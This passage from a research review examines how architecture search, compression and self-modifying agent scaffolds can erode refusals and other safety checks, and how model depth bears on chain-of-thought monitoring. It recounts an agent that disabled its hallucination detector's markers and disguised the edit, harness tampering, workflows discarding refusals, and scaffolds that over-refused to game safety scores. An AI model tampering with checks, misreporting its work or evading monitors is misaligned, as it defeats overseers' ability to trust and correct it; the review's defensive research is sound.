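*Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) automates a simpler choice, the order of a language model's attention layers and ordinary layers, without using AI agents. A 32-layer model has over 4 billion possible orders. Composer uses Bayesian optimization, which predicts promising candidates from past results, and scores small models only on validation accuracy. Its best designs use about one attention layer for every two ordinary ones. Scaled up, they beat Meta's Llama 3.2 by 2 to 2.1% on language tasks while running faster and using less memory, but none of these measures concerns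 safety.

Composer also has a step that could remove a part that every good candidate contains. To reduce noise, it combines the top designs by keeping the most common layer at each position, rather than returning the single best design. Composer's search did not include safety layers, but if five top designs each had one at a different position, the vote at every position would be at least four to one against it, and the final network would have none.

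*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Composer, presents two systems in which AI agents design architectures. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange layers in models with a few million weights. The search produced 14 designs, which the researchers scaled up to as many as 3 billion weights. At 1 billion weights, two of them improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8% over Llama 3.2. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tests with long documents, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human ones. The headline results cover accuracy, loss and how efficiently the designs scale, but no safety properties.

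Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, extend ASI-Arch's approach to training data and learning algorithms. Their results on architecture are the same 1,773 rounds, the same 105 designs and the same table of scores, so they don't count as a second piece of evidence. (The two papers disagree on how much text the largest models trained on: 15 billion tokens in one and 100 billion in the other.)

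Agents can be useful even when their freedom is limited. In the system built by Jeong and colleagues, the language model divides the starting network into named slots, and a conventional search then swaps what goes into them. Engineers could keep a safety module in place by leaving it out of the slots.

### Unmeasured is not the same as lost

| Search | What the researchers measured | Safety-related test |
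|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve (architecture) | Loss, language benchmarks, an AI judge's rating | Accuracy on BBQ, only after selection |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss, common sense, retrieval, training speed | None |
| AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design | Accuracy, loss, scaling, long-document tasks | None in the headline results |
| Composer | Validation accuracy in the search, then loss, task accuracy, speed and memory | None in the search or the headline results |

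The one exception is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, as one of six extra tests of general ability for the five finalists. DeltaNet answered 29.53% correctly and the finalists between 29.95% and 31.46%, but guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes, which is what matters for bias. So although the scores give no sign that the search made bias worse, they provide little assurance that it didn't.

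Nothing in these searches shows that a safety property disappeared. Most of the designs had no safety module in the first place. A refusal test would have been nearly meaningless because the models had only learned to predict text, and developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in later training. Other properties could have been measured, including calibration, memorization of private text and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Testing showed that image classifiers designed by automated search were easier to attack than hand-designed ones. This is a reason to run similar tests on language models, but their layouts are too different for it to predict the results.

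A useful experiment would measure one such property in DeltaNet, the winning designs, and working designs that the search did not select, all trained the same way. Including the unselected designs would show whether a change came from selection or from the kinds of code that agents write. Xu and colleagues have released all 105 designs and the search software. Their 1,773 small trials took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so retraining the 105 designs and DeltaNet at that size would take roughly 600 GPU-hours.

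## Shrinking a trained language model: which parts go, and what happens to safe behavior

The models from the agent-run searches had only learned to predict text, so they had little safe behavior to lose. A search can also start from a finished chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and replace or delete its least valuable parts to make it faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used such a method to cut a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. Tests of shrunken models show that refusals can weaken a lot while accuracy barely changes, although some models refuse more than before.

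### How Puzzle chooses which blocks to keep

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's 80-layer chat model. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The search space includes six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, ranging from keeping the original to removing the part entirely. That gives 54 combinations per layer and $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible models.

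Puzzle trains each replacement separately to copy the output of the original part. It then puts that one replacement into the otherwise unchanged model and measures how far the predictions shift, using the KL divergence

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the original model's probability that token $i$ comes next and $q_i$ is the altered model's. The score is the average over many tokens of text, and zero means no shift. To estimate the damage in a whole design, Puzzle adds up the scores of its replacements. A solver then picks one version of each layer so that the total is as low as possible within limits on memory and speed. Suppose two layers take 10 milliseconds each, lighter versions take 4, and the lighter versions score 0.02 and 0.05. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the solver replaces only the first layer.

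The chosen design, Nemotron-51B, keeps layers 16 to 42 at full size and makes most of its computing savings in the layers before and after them. Across a range of speed targets, the solver removed attention completely from some layers but never completely removed a feed-forward part. After more training to imitate the original, the model kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on average and ran up to 2.17 times as fast. It scored 58.63% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, compared with 59.86% for the original. The main comparison does not test refusals.

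Selection makes much more difference here than in the DARTS space, where random designs did nearly as well as searched ones. Random combinations of Puzzle's trained parts that ran at the same speed scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.7% for Nemotron-51B. The measure used to choose parts therefore matters a great deal. In an experiment on a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues scored replacement parts by accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects instead of by KL divergence. The model's accuracy on the other half rose from 64.94% to 66.24%, but its conversation rating fell from 8.06 to 7.57 out of 10.

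Scoring by KL divergence should preserve safe behavior better than scoring by accuracy, because KL divergence penalizes any departure from the original model's outputs, including a lost refusal. This only works if the text used for scoring contains refusals. Even then, the score is averaged over many tokens, so a large shift on the few that decide a refusal barely changes it. The loss in the agent-run searches has the same weakness.

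Adding up scores measured one layer at a time can also miss a loss of safe behavior. If either of two layers is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is replaced, so both look safe to replace. But a model with both layers replaced no longer refuses.

### Scoring an ability that the usual measure misses

NVIDIA's engineers ran into a similar blind spot with long texts. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, shrank OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion weights. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The search removed a quarter of the experts and limited attention in 8 of the 18 full-attention layers to the latest 8,192 tokens. On a machine with eight GPUs,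 the smaller model ran 1.22 times as fast as the original on short texts and 1.63 times as fast on long ones. On a single GPU, it ran 2.82 times as fast on long texts.

The engineers' usual score mostly reflects nearby words, so it was a poor guide to which attention layers the model needs for distant ones. They instead scored those replacements on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. A safety benchmark could be used the same way, but the results suggest that it may not fully preserve safe behavior. At the highest reasoning setting, the finished model's accuracy on the benchmark used for scoring fell from 46.75% to 40.75%, while its accuracy on RULER, another long-text test, rose from 45.82% to 56.02%.

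The engineers ranked the experts on math, code, general reasoning and instruction following. An expert that mattered mainly for responding to harmful requests would have ranked low. Their accuracy tests don't include refusals either, so the results don't show whether the search removed such an expert.

In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose which attention layers to keep based on how much each mattered for specific abilities. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 attention layers, and kept full attention in only the two layers that mattered most for retrieving facts from a text. They limited attention to a window in two other layers, which mattered most for the MMLU benchmark, and used linear attention, which needs less computation, in the remaining 24. On texts of 256,000 tokens, the new model generated up to 53.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model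 of similar size. It scored 47.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 46.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The layers that were critical for MMLU were not necessarily important for retrieval. If refusals depend on a different set of layers, a search guided by performance on those two tasks would replace those layers. Engineers could reserve a layer or two for refusals, though the model would run somewhat slower.

### What early tests of compressed models found

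Most safety tests concern simpler compression methods. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits without changing the model's layout. Pruning removes individual weights, or whole experts or layers. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models with five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models with 4-bit weights stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved ethics and fairness. Quantizing to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights significantly reduced trustworthiness, and ordinary performance tests did not reveal the added risk.

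*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compressing a language model can reduce its toxic output while worsening how it represents social groups. It also found that stronger compression affects some protected groups more than others, a difference that an average over groups can hide.

Newer work mostly finds that pruning is riskier than quantization. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals in these models, which take images as well as text, changed sharply as pruning rose from 30% to 50% of weights, while 4-bit quantization preserved refusals better. The study also separates real refusals from incoherent output, which matters because a badly damaged model may neither refuse nor give usable help.

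### Refusals when only the layout changes

Compression usually changes layout and weights together, so a loss of safety could come from either. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) isolates the layout by keeping every weight the same. It ran nine mixture-of-experts models with about two-thirds of the usual number of experts for each token, a common way to speed up such models. Each model then received 472 harmful requests wrapped in instructions not to refuse, and another model judged the answers. The table shows the seven models in the main test.

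| Model | Experts per token | Rescales the remaining experts | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite | 6 → 4 | Yes | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight | 6 → 4 | Yes | 86.9% | 81.6% |

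The first three models became clearly less safe, and the last two became safer. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss of safety. The judge counted many partial answers as harmful. Human annotators, who counted only clearly harmful responses, found a smaller rise in harmful responses on Qwen1.5-MoE (13.6 points) and no significant rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

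The third column points to how a layer combines its experts. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. If the four weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, they total 0.7. Removing the last expert lowers the total to 0.6, so the experts contribute less to the output than they did in training. Models that rescale the weights to a fixed total mostly kept their refusals. When the researchers kept all the experts but shrank their weights to the lower total, harmful answers rose on all three affected models. When they removed experts but restored the original total, harmful answers rose only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

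General damage to the model does not explain the result. An official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE, with the same layout and altered weights, lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful answers fell by 8.5 points. (Quantization does not usually help this much. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite work by Prasad and Pal (2026) that found it close to neutral for most models.)

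The same study includes the most direct test of this report's question in the literature. It applies an architecture search to trained models without changing their weights, and measures refusals. The search method, LExI, uses an evolutionary search to choose how many experts each layer runs. It scores the choices by how much a layer's output changes when fewer experts process random numbers, so refusals cannot affect the score. After the search, the share of harmful answers to 448 harmful requests rose from 35.7% to 51.8% on Qwen1.5-MoE, from 15.6% to 46.4% on OLMoE, and from 51.3% to 67.0% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

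On OLMoE, that rise of 30.8 points is about three times the rise from removing the same number of experts in every layer, even though the search kept slightly more experts in total. The comparison is rough because the requests and the limits on answer length differed, but it suggests that choosing experts carefully by the wrong score can be worse for safety than removing them evenly.

### Refusals when whole layers disappear

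In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed the layers that changed their input least, measured by the cosine distance between input and output. Two of the models lost 2 of their 16 layers, one lost 4 of 24 and one lost 7 of 28. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the deletion and 29% to 51% afterwards, with the remaining weights unchanged.

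Math and the use of software tools were more fragile than refusals, with all four models keeping at most 7% of their original scores on them. The study counted refusals without judging whether the other responses were harmful, so some of the unsafe prompts that the models no longer refused may have received useless answers. The mixture-of-experts models failed differently, staying competent while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

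### How localized is safe behavior?

A search that scores models only on general ability can damage refusals without hurting accuracy if refusals depend on parts that contribute little to anything else. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite several studies that traced refusals in mixture-of-experts models to a few experts and routers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the weights that produce harmful text are more concentrated in models that have had safety training.

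The vision-language study found the opposite. It identified 30 components that seemed critical for safety, but disabling them in a heavily pruned model had about the same effect as disabling random ones (32.5% and 32.6% real refusals, respectively). The study concludes that safe behavior is distributed across the network.

Both can be true because many components may contribute to one narrow signal. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's internal state separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. In the *SafeStart* experiments, running fewer experts pushed the state at the end of the prompt toward the "harmless" side. Moving it back along that direction removed 97% of the rise in harmful answers that came from the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% on OLMoE. Moving it along random directions did not help. A modest loss spread over many layers could therefore change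 a decision that no single layer controls, and a score based on testing one replacement at a time would probably miss it.

Refusals can also drop when the model itself is unchanged. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) studied systems that compress the text a model reads and found that refusals dropped and harmful inputs shifted away from the same kind of direction. The paper suggests that a compressor trained only to preserve meaning is not rewarded for preserving the signal that triggers refusals.

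### Keeping refusals in a smaller model

The simplest remedy is to include harmful requests in the data that determines which parts are important. This may not be enough. Dhoka and colleagues took 21 of their 126 scoring examples from a set of safety prompts and matching harmless ones, and refusals still fell in every model. Their score measures how much a layer changes its input, and a small change can be the one that a refusal depends on. (They didn't repeat the deletion without the safety examples, so these may have helped a little.)

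Measuring refusals directly would be better. Puzzle's solver could take a further constraint,

$$\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le R$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses version $j$ and 0 otherwise, $r_{ij}$ is the drop in refusals when that is the only replacement, and $R$ is the largest total drop that the engineers accept. With 13 replacements for each of 80 layers, this takes 1,040 tests. In the *SafeStart* experiments, a test with 1,416 requests took minutes on one GPU, though it would take longer on a 70-billion-weight model. Since drops may not simply add up, engineers would also have to test the assembled model.

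**Protecting a part** can preserve most of the speed gain if engineers know where the damage arises. Of the 101 responses on Qwen1.5-MoE that turned harmful with fewer experts, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. *SafeStart* therefore runs all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. On the three affected models, this limited the change in harmful answers to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at moderate loads. It also worked with LExI, reducing harmful answers on OLMoE from 46.4% back to 18.5%. It works less well when the decision to comply comes later in the response.

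Retraining can restore refusals, but the resulting behavior depends on the training examples. The Qwen model in the layer-deletion study originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on an even mix of data that included safety examples, it again refused most unsafe prompts and too many harmless ones. A planning program that divided the same amount of training among six abilities allocated none to safety examples, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

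The program's safety score barely changed, from 73% for the original model to 72% for the retrained one, because it averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The first fell from 97% to 50%, while the second rose from 49% to 94%. A separate minimum for each rate would have caught the drop in refusals.

Retraining also makes it harder to tell what caused a change in behavior. Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron both changed the model's layout and then trained it on billions of tokens, so a refusal test on the finished models could not separate the two effects. To separate them, engineers could give the original model the same extra training and compare its refusals with those of the smaller model.

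## AI agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

A language model usually works inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that make it an agent. A search can rewrite the scaffold without changing the model. In some systems, the agent rewrites its own scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that changes its own tools while it works on a software task.

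A safety module in a scaffold is often an explicit step, such as a second model that reviews each answer or a rule that makes the agent ask a person before it deletes files. Removing the step takes one edit and no retraining.

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding follow the same basic loop as architecture search, so the reasons a scaffold keeps or loses a part also apply to neural networks, though the measured rates of keeping or losing one don't. Scaffolds are easier to inspect, because comparing two versions of the code shows that a review step is gone, whereas a neural detector can stop working while its layout stays the same. Scaffolds can also be easier to corrupt, because an agent that edits its own code may be able to edit the logs its score depends on, while a DARTS cell can't change the code that computes its loss.

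### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with coding tests.

The system started with a single agent, made up of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring. The parent analyzed the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The new agent then attempted 10 coding tasks, 50 more if it could still edit code, and another 140 if it was among the best so far. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench,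 a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% without any change to the model's weights.

The archive accepts an agent only if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. This constrains the agent's function, since merely containing an editing tool is not enough. No similar rule protects a safety step. The scores are also noisy. An agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so a review step that lowers the score by 1 point would be hard to distinguish from one that has no effect.

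### The agent that removed its markers

In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using a tool, including reports that tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later relied on these false reports because they stayed in the text it was reading.

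Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix the problem. The scaffold put markers in its log whenever a tool ran, and a detector checked whether the same markers appeared in the model's own text, which would mean the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored between 0 and 2, averaged over three tasks. They earned the first point for showing no imitation and the second for using tools in every call.

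Over 150 rounds, the best agent that didn't game the score reached 1.67. Changes in its ancestry included better logging and attempts to delete invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent tool results.

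Sakana AI reports that the developers caught this edit because the system keeps a traceable history of every code change. It would otherwise have been easy to miss, because the code comments described it as a switch to a structured log format, which looks like routine tidying to a reviewer who doesn't know what the markers are for.

Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when the agent could see the functions that searched for the markers. Hiding those functions from the agent wasn't enough to prevent gaming, because they depended on markers written by code that the agent could edit.

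This was one experiment with an unusual score, and the researchers found no harmful or malicious behavior in their other runs. A later audit suggests that less dramatic problems are common. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search published runs for edits that distort results or break rules, such as overwriting a recorded accuracy. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The system's final best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some made in the first ten rounds.

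The true rate could be quite different. In tests with planted edits, the auditing model caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If it wrongly flags harmless edits as often in real code, a round with ten of them has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The audit also counts lapses such as incomplete records, many of which may be unrelated to safety.

### A workflow search that reduced refusals

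In the marker case, someone had added the detector on purpose, but a scaffold can also weaken a safety property that comes from the model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AFlow, which searches for better workflows, the sequences of model calls that an agent makes. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of workflow versions and uses the scores so far to decide which branch to extend.

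The search started with a single step that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate an answer. It ran for 20 rounds and scored workflows only on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Shao and colleagues took the workflow that did best on the HumanEval test set and gave it requests for malicious code, which the search had never used.

| Workflow | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
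| Original single step | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Best workflow from the search | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Same workflow, with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers independently, then used an "ensemble" step to choose among them. This looked innocuous and is a sensible way to write better code, but the ensemble step tended to choose more detailed answers. In one case, it rejected a harmless simulation in favor of a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server.

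A simple calculation shows how much damage such a step can do. Suppose the model refuses each attempt with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the ensemble step picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. The workflow then refuses

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck. They ran the model at a low temperature, a setting that makes repeated answers similar, so three attempts at the same request would often agree.

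The model still tended to refuse here, but the workflow discarded many of its refusals. The search had not deleted any safety module. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to the ensemble step to pay attention to safety, which restored about a quarter of the lost refusals and reversed about a fifth of the rise in successful attacks. This instruction can't help much if all three answers are harmful.

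Similarly, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it kept notes on its own work, collecting strategies from software tasks over three rounds. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision each time raised the rate to 66.9%.

### AgentBreeder: scoring safety along with capability

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) includes safety in the score that guides its search for scaffolds. The search starts with seven human-designed scaffolds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones in each of 20 generations by changing one scaffold or combining two. The search groups similar scaffolds and draws parents from the Pareto front of each group. To measure safety, it sends each scaffold 100 harmful requests disguised to get past refusals, and a language model judges the responses against a list of principles.

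Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each time with a different test of capability. The table shows the scaffold with the highest combined score from each run, excluding any that gamed the safety test. The seven starting scaffolds scored 18.0% to 40.8% on safety and 85.2% to 87.2% on TruthfulQA, the test of helpfulness.

| Capability test | Best starting scaffold | Chosen scaffold | Its safety | Its helpfulness |
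|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Safety rose by an average of 79.4% over the safest starting scaffold. On DROP, the chosen scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting one, although Rosser and Foerster conclude that capability stayed the same or improved. Another scaffold from the same run improved on both measures, scoring 79.0 on DROP and 46.4% on safety, but its gain in safety was much smaller.

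Rosser and Foerster found, using the helpfulness test, that some scaffolds raised their safety scores by refusing almost everything outside the capability test. The safest one in the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness.

The researchers also ran the search with capability as the only objective. The three scaffolds it found scored 39.4% to 58.0% on safety, compared with 17.8% to 55.6% for three starting scaffolds, and the researchers saw no strong tendency for the search to raise or lower safety. This seems to conflict with the AFlow result, but the starting scaffolds had no special safety step that the search could remove, and the tasks and workflows also differed. One of the starting scaffolds samples several answers and combines them, much like AFlow's ensemble. It was less safe than a single-answer scaffold in one experiment and safer in another, so ensembles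 don't always weaken refusals.

In the runs that scored safety, Claude also had a list of suggested safety changes, such as adding an ethical oversight agent or a default answer for harmful requests. It did not have this list in the capability-only runs, so some of the improvement may come from the suggestions rather than the score. Starting both searches from a scaffold with a working oversight agent would show more directly whether a search for capability removes that agent.

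### Testing whether self-modification causes the failures

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the study by Shao and colleagues for comparing overall safety before and after the agents changed themselves, without showing that those changes caused the failures. Chance or some other factor could have contributed. The ensemble example offers a plausible mechanism for the workflow result, but the experiment followed only one search.

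Das and colleagues paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that couldn't modify itself. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and financial and health records. Each of 48 task sequences began with ordinary tasks, during which the self-modifying agent could update its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze that agent and gave both versions a set of safety tests. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task but never on whether they had done so safely.

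In the selected tests, the self-modifying agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 cases (43.9%), while their unmodified partners failed in none. The self-modifying agents also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%). But the partners' lack of failures is largely a result of how the tests were selected, which involved rewriting them repeatedly to find cases where the modified agent failed and its partner stayed safe.

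The results for all the candidate tests, including those the researchers didn't select, are more informative. Across the full set, the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and their partners failed 833 (24.3%). Only the modified agent failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because these candidates came from the same search for failures.

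Tools were the most vulnerable part, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that could still redact sensitive details but no longer did so by default, so anyone who forgot to request redaction was unprotected.

The paired design lets researchers attribute failures to self-modification as a whole. Das and colleagues acknowledge that attributing them to a particular tool would require a comparison with an agent that differs only in that tool. Such a comparison is easier with scaffolds than with neural networks, because engineers can restore the old version of one file without retraining anything.

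### Unrewarded checks and penalized checks

A check is a neutral part of a workflow if it doesn't affect the score. AFlow's programming problems contained no harmful requests, so a workflow could stop refusing such requests without losing points.

A check that triggers a penalty lowers the agent's score. The marker case is an especially bad example because the detector lowered the score by working correctly. Suppose an agent reports 100 test results, invents 30 of them, and loses a point for each invented result that the detector catches. If the detector is perfect, disabling it raises the score by 30 points. If the agent had invented only 2 results, the gain would be 2 points. The incentive to disable the detector is therefore strongest when the detector is most needed. Getting the agent to stop inventing results would raise the score just as much, but disabling the detector may take fewer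 edits.

Redaction is unrewarded if the score ignores privacy, and it is penalized if a user or an automated judge marks redacted answers as incomplete. Das and colleagues found that pressure for complete information caused many of the privacy failures.

**Adding safety tests to the score** can protect a safety check that the score would not otherwise reward. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests including these tests in the benchmark that each new version has to pass. If 6 of 60 tasks were harmful requests, an agent that no longer refused any of them would lose 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice despite the noise. The tests should also include harmless requests.

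If a check lowers an agent's score, the agent can raise its score by removing the check, so the check needs protection from the agent's edits. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), all the safeguards are in parts that the agent can't modify. These safeguards include a fixed interface for running the agent, a filter that rejects edits to anything outside the scaffold, and a scan for attempts to game the tests. The data that a check uses also needs protection. In the marker case, the fixed part of the system should have recorded the tool calls.

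Locking the checks in place would not have prevented AFlow's loss of refusals, because no check was missing. Engineers would have had to test refusals on the finished workflow. Monitoring the agent's reasoning can also help, but it may miss a fault inside a tool. Das and colleagues' chain-of-thought monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools. An agent can reason carefully and then call a tool that leaves out the redaction, so engineers also need to run new tools on sensitive records and inspect the output.

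## Readable reasoning in deployed models: a safety property that depends on depth

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch only what the model writes down. Today's language models write down a great deal, partly because their architecture gives them no other way to work through a long chain of steps. Readable reasoning is therefore a safety property that depends on architecture, and companies already rely on it to oversee the models they sell. Either a change of architecture or an ordinary improvement in the model can weaken it.

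### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

A transformer produces text one token at a time, running through its layers once, from first to last, for each token. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information can move to higher layers and later tokens. The last layer's result returns to the first layer only as the chosen token, which is added to the model's input for the next step.

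Suppose a problem has 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and each of a model's 60 layers can do one step. A single pass covers 60 steps, so the model needs 17 passes and has to write down at least 16 intermediate results. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to the working a person jots down during a hard math problem.

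*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, bases part of its case for monitoring on this limit. The limit applies only to steps that must happen in order, since a transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel within one pass. It also doesn't make the text honest, because a model could in principle hide its intermediate results in innocent-looking words.

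### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative. They defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. To measure it, they break the network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and count the operations on the longest path. Counting layers would be simpler, but people disagree about what counts as a layer.

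Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up. Eight numbers, for example, take three levels, with four sums in the first, two in the second and one in the third. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

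Several circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Nobody can search through all of them, so in practice the calculated depth is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also released a program that takes a few seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

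How depth grows depends on the type of architecture. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $D$ is the width, the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
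| Latent reasoning, with $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps that are not text | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Any model that stores unreadable memories and rewrites them later | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

These results depend heavily on which steps count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgment. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research propose a firmer rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A step counts if the model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating text or other media that people understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat its tokens as a code for something else. Training also must not send gradients back through the step.

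They call the result NLS depth. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $d$ is the width, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round up. The first term comes from multiplying matrices, which involves adding up many numbers. The second comes from attention, which adds up contributions from the whole text, and the 17 covers the rest for typical settings.

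A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the width adds only 240 to this depth, and doubling the length of the text adds 60. Running all the layers twice for each token raises it to 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 reasoning steps without turning any of them into text, the depth is about 5.2 million.

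Figures from the two methods are not comparable. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half the earlier bound, because they let a single operation do more. They recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running the same layers twice would double depth immediately.

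### Looped and latent reasoning

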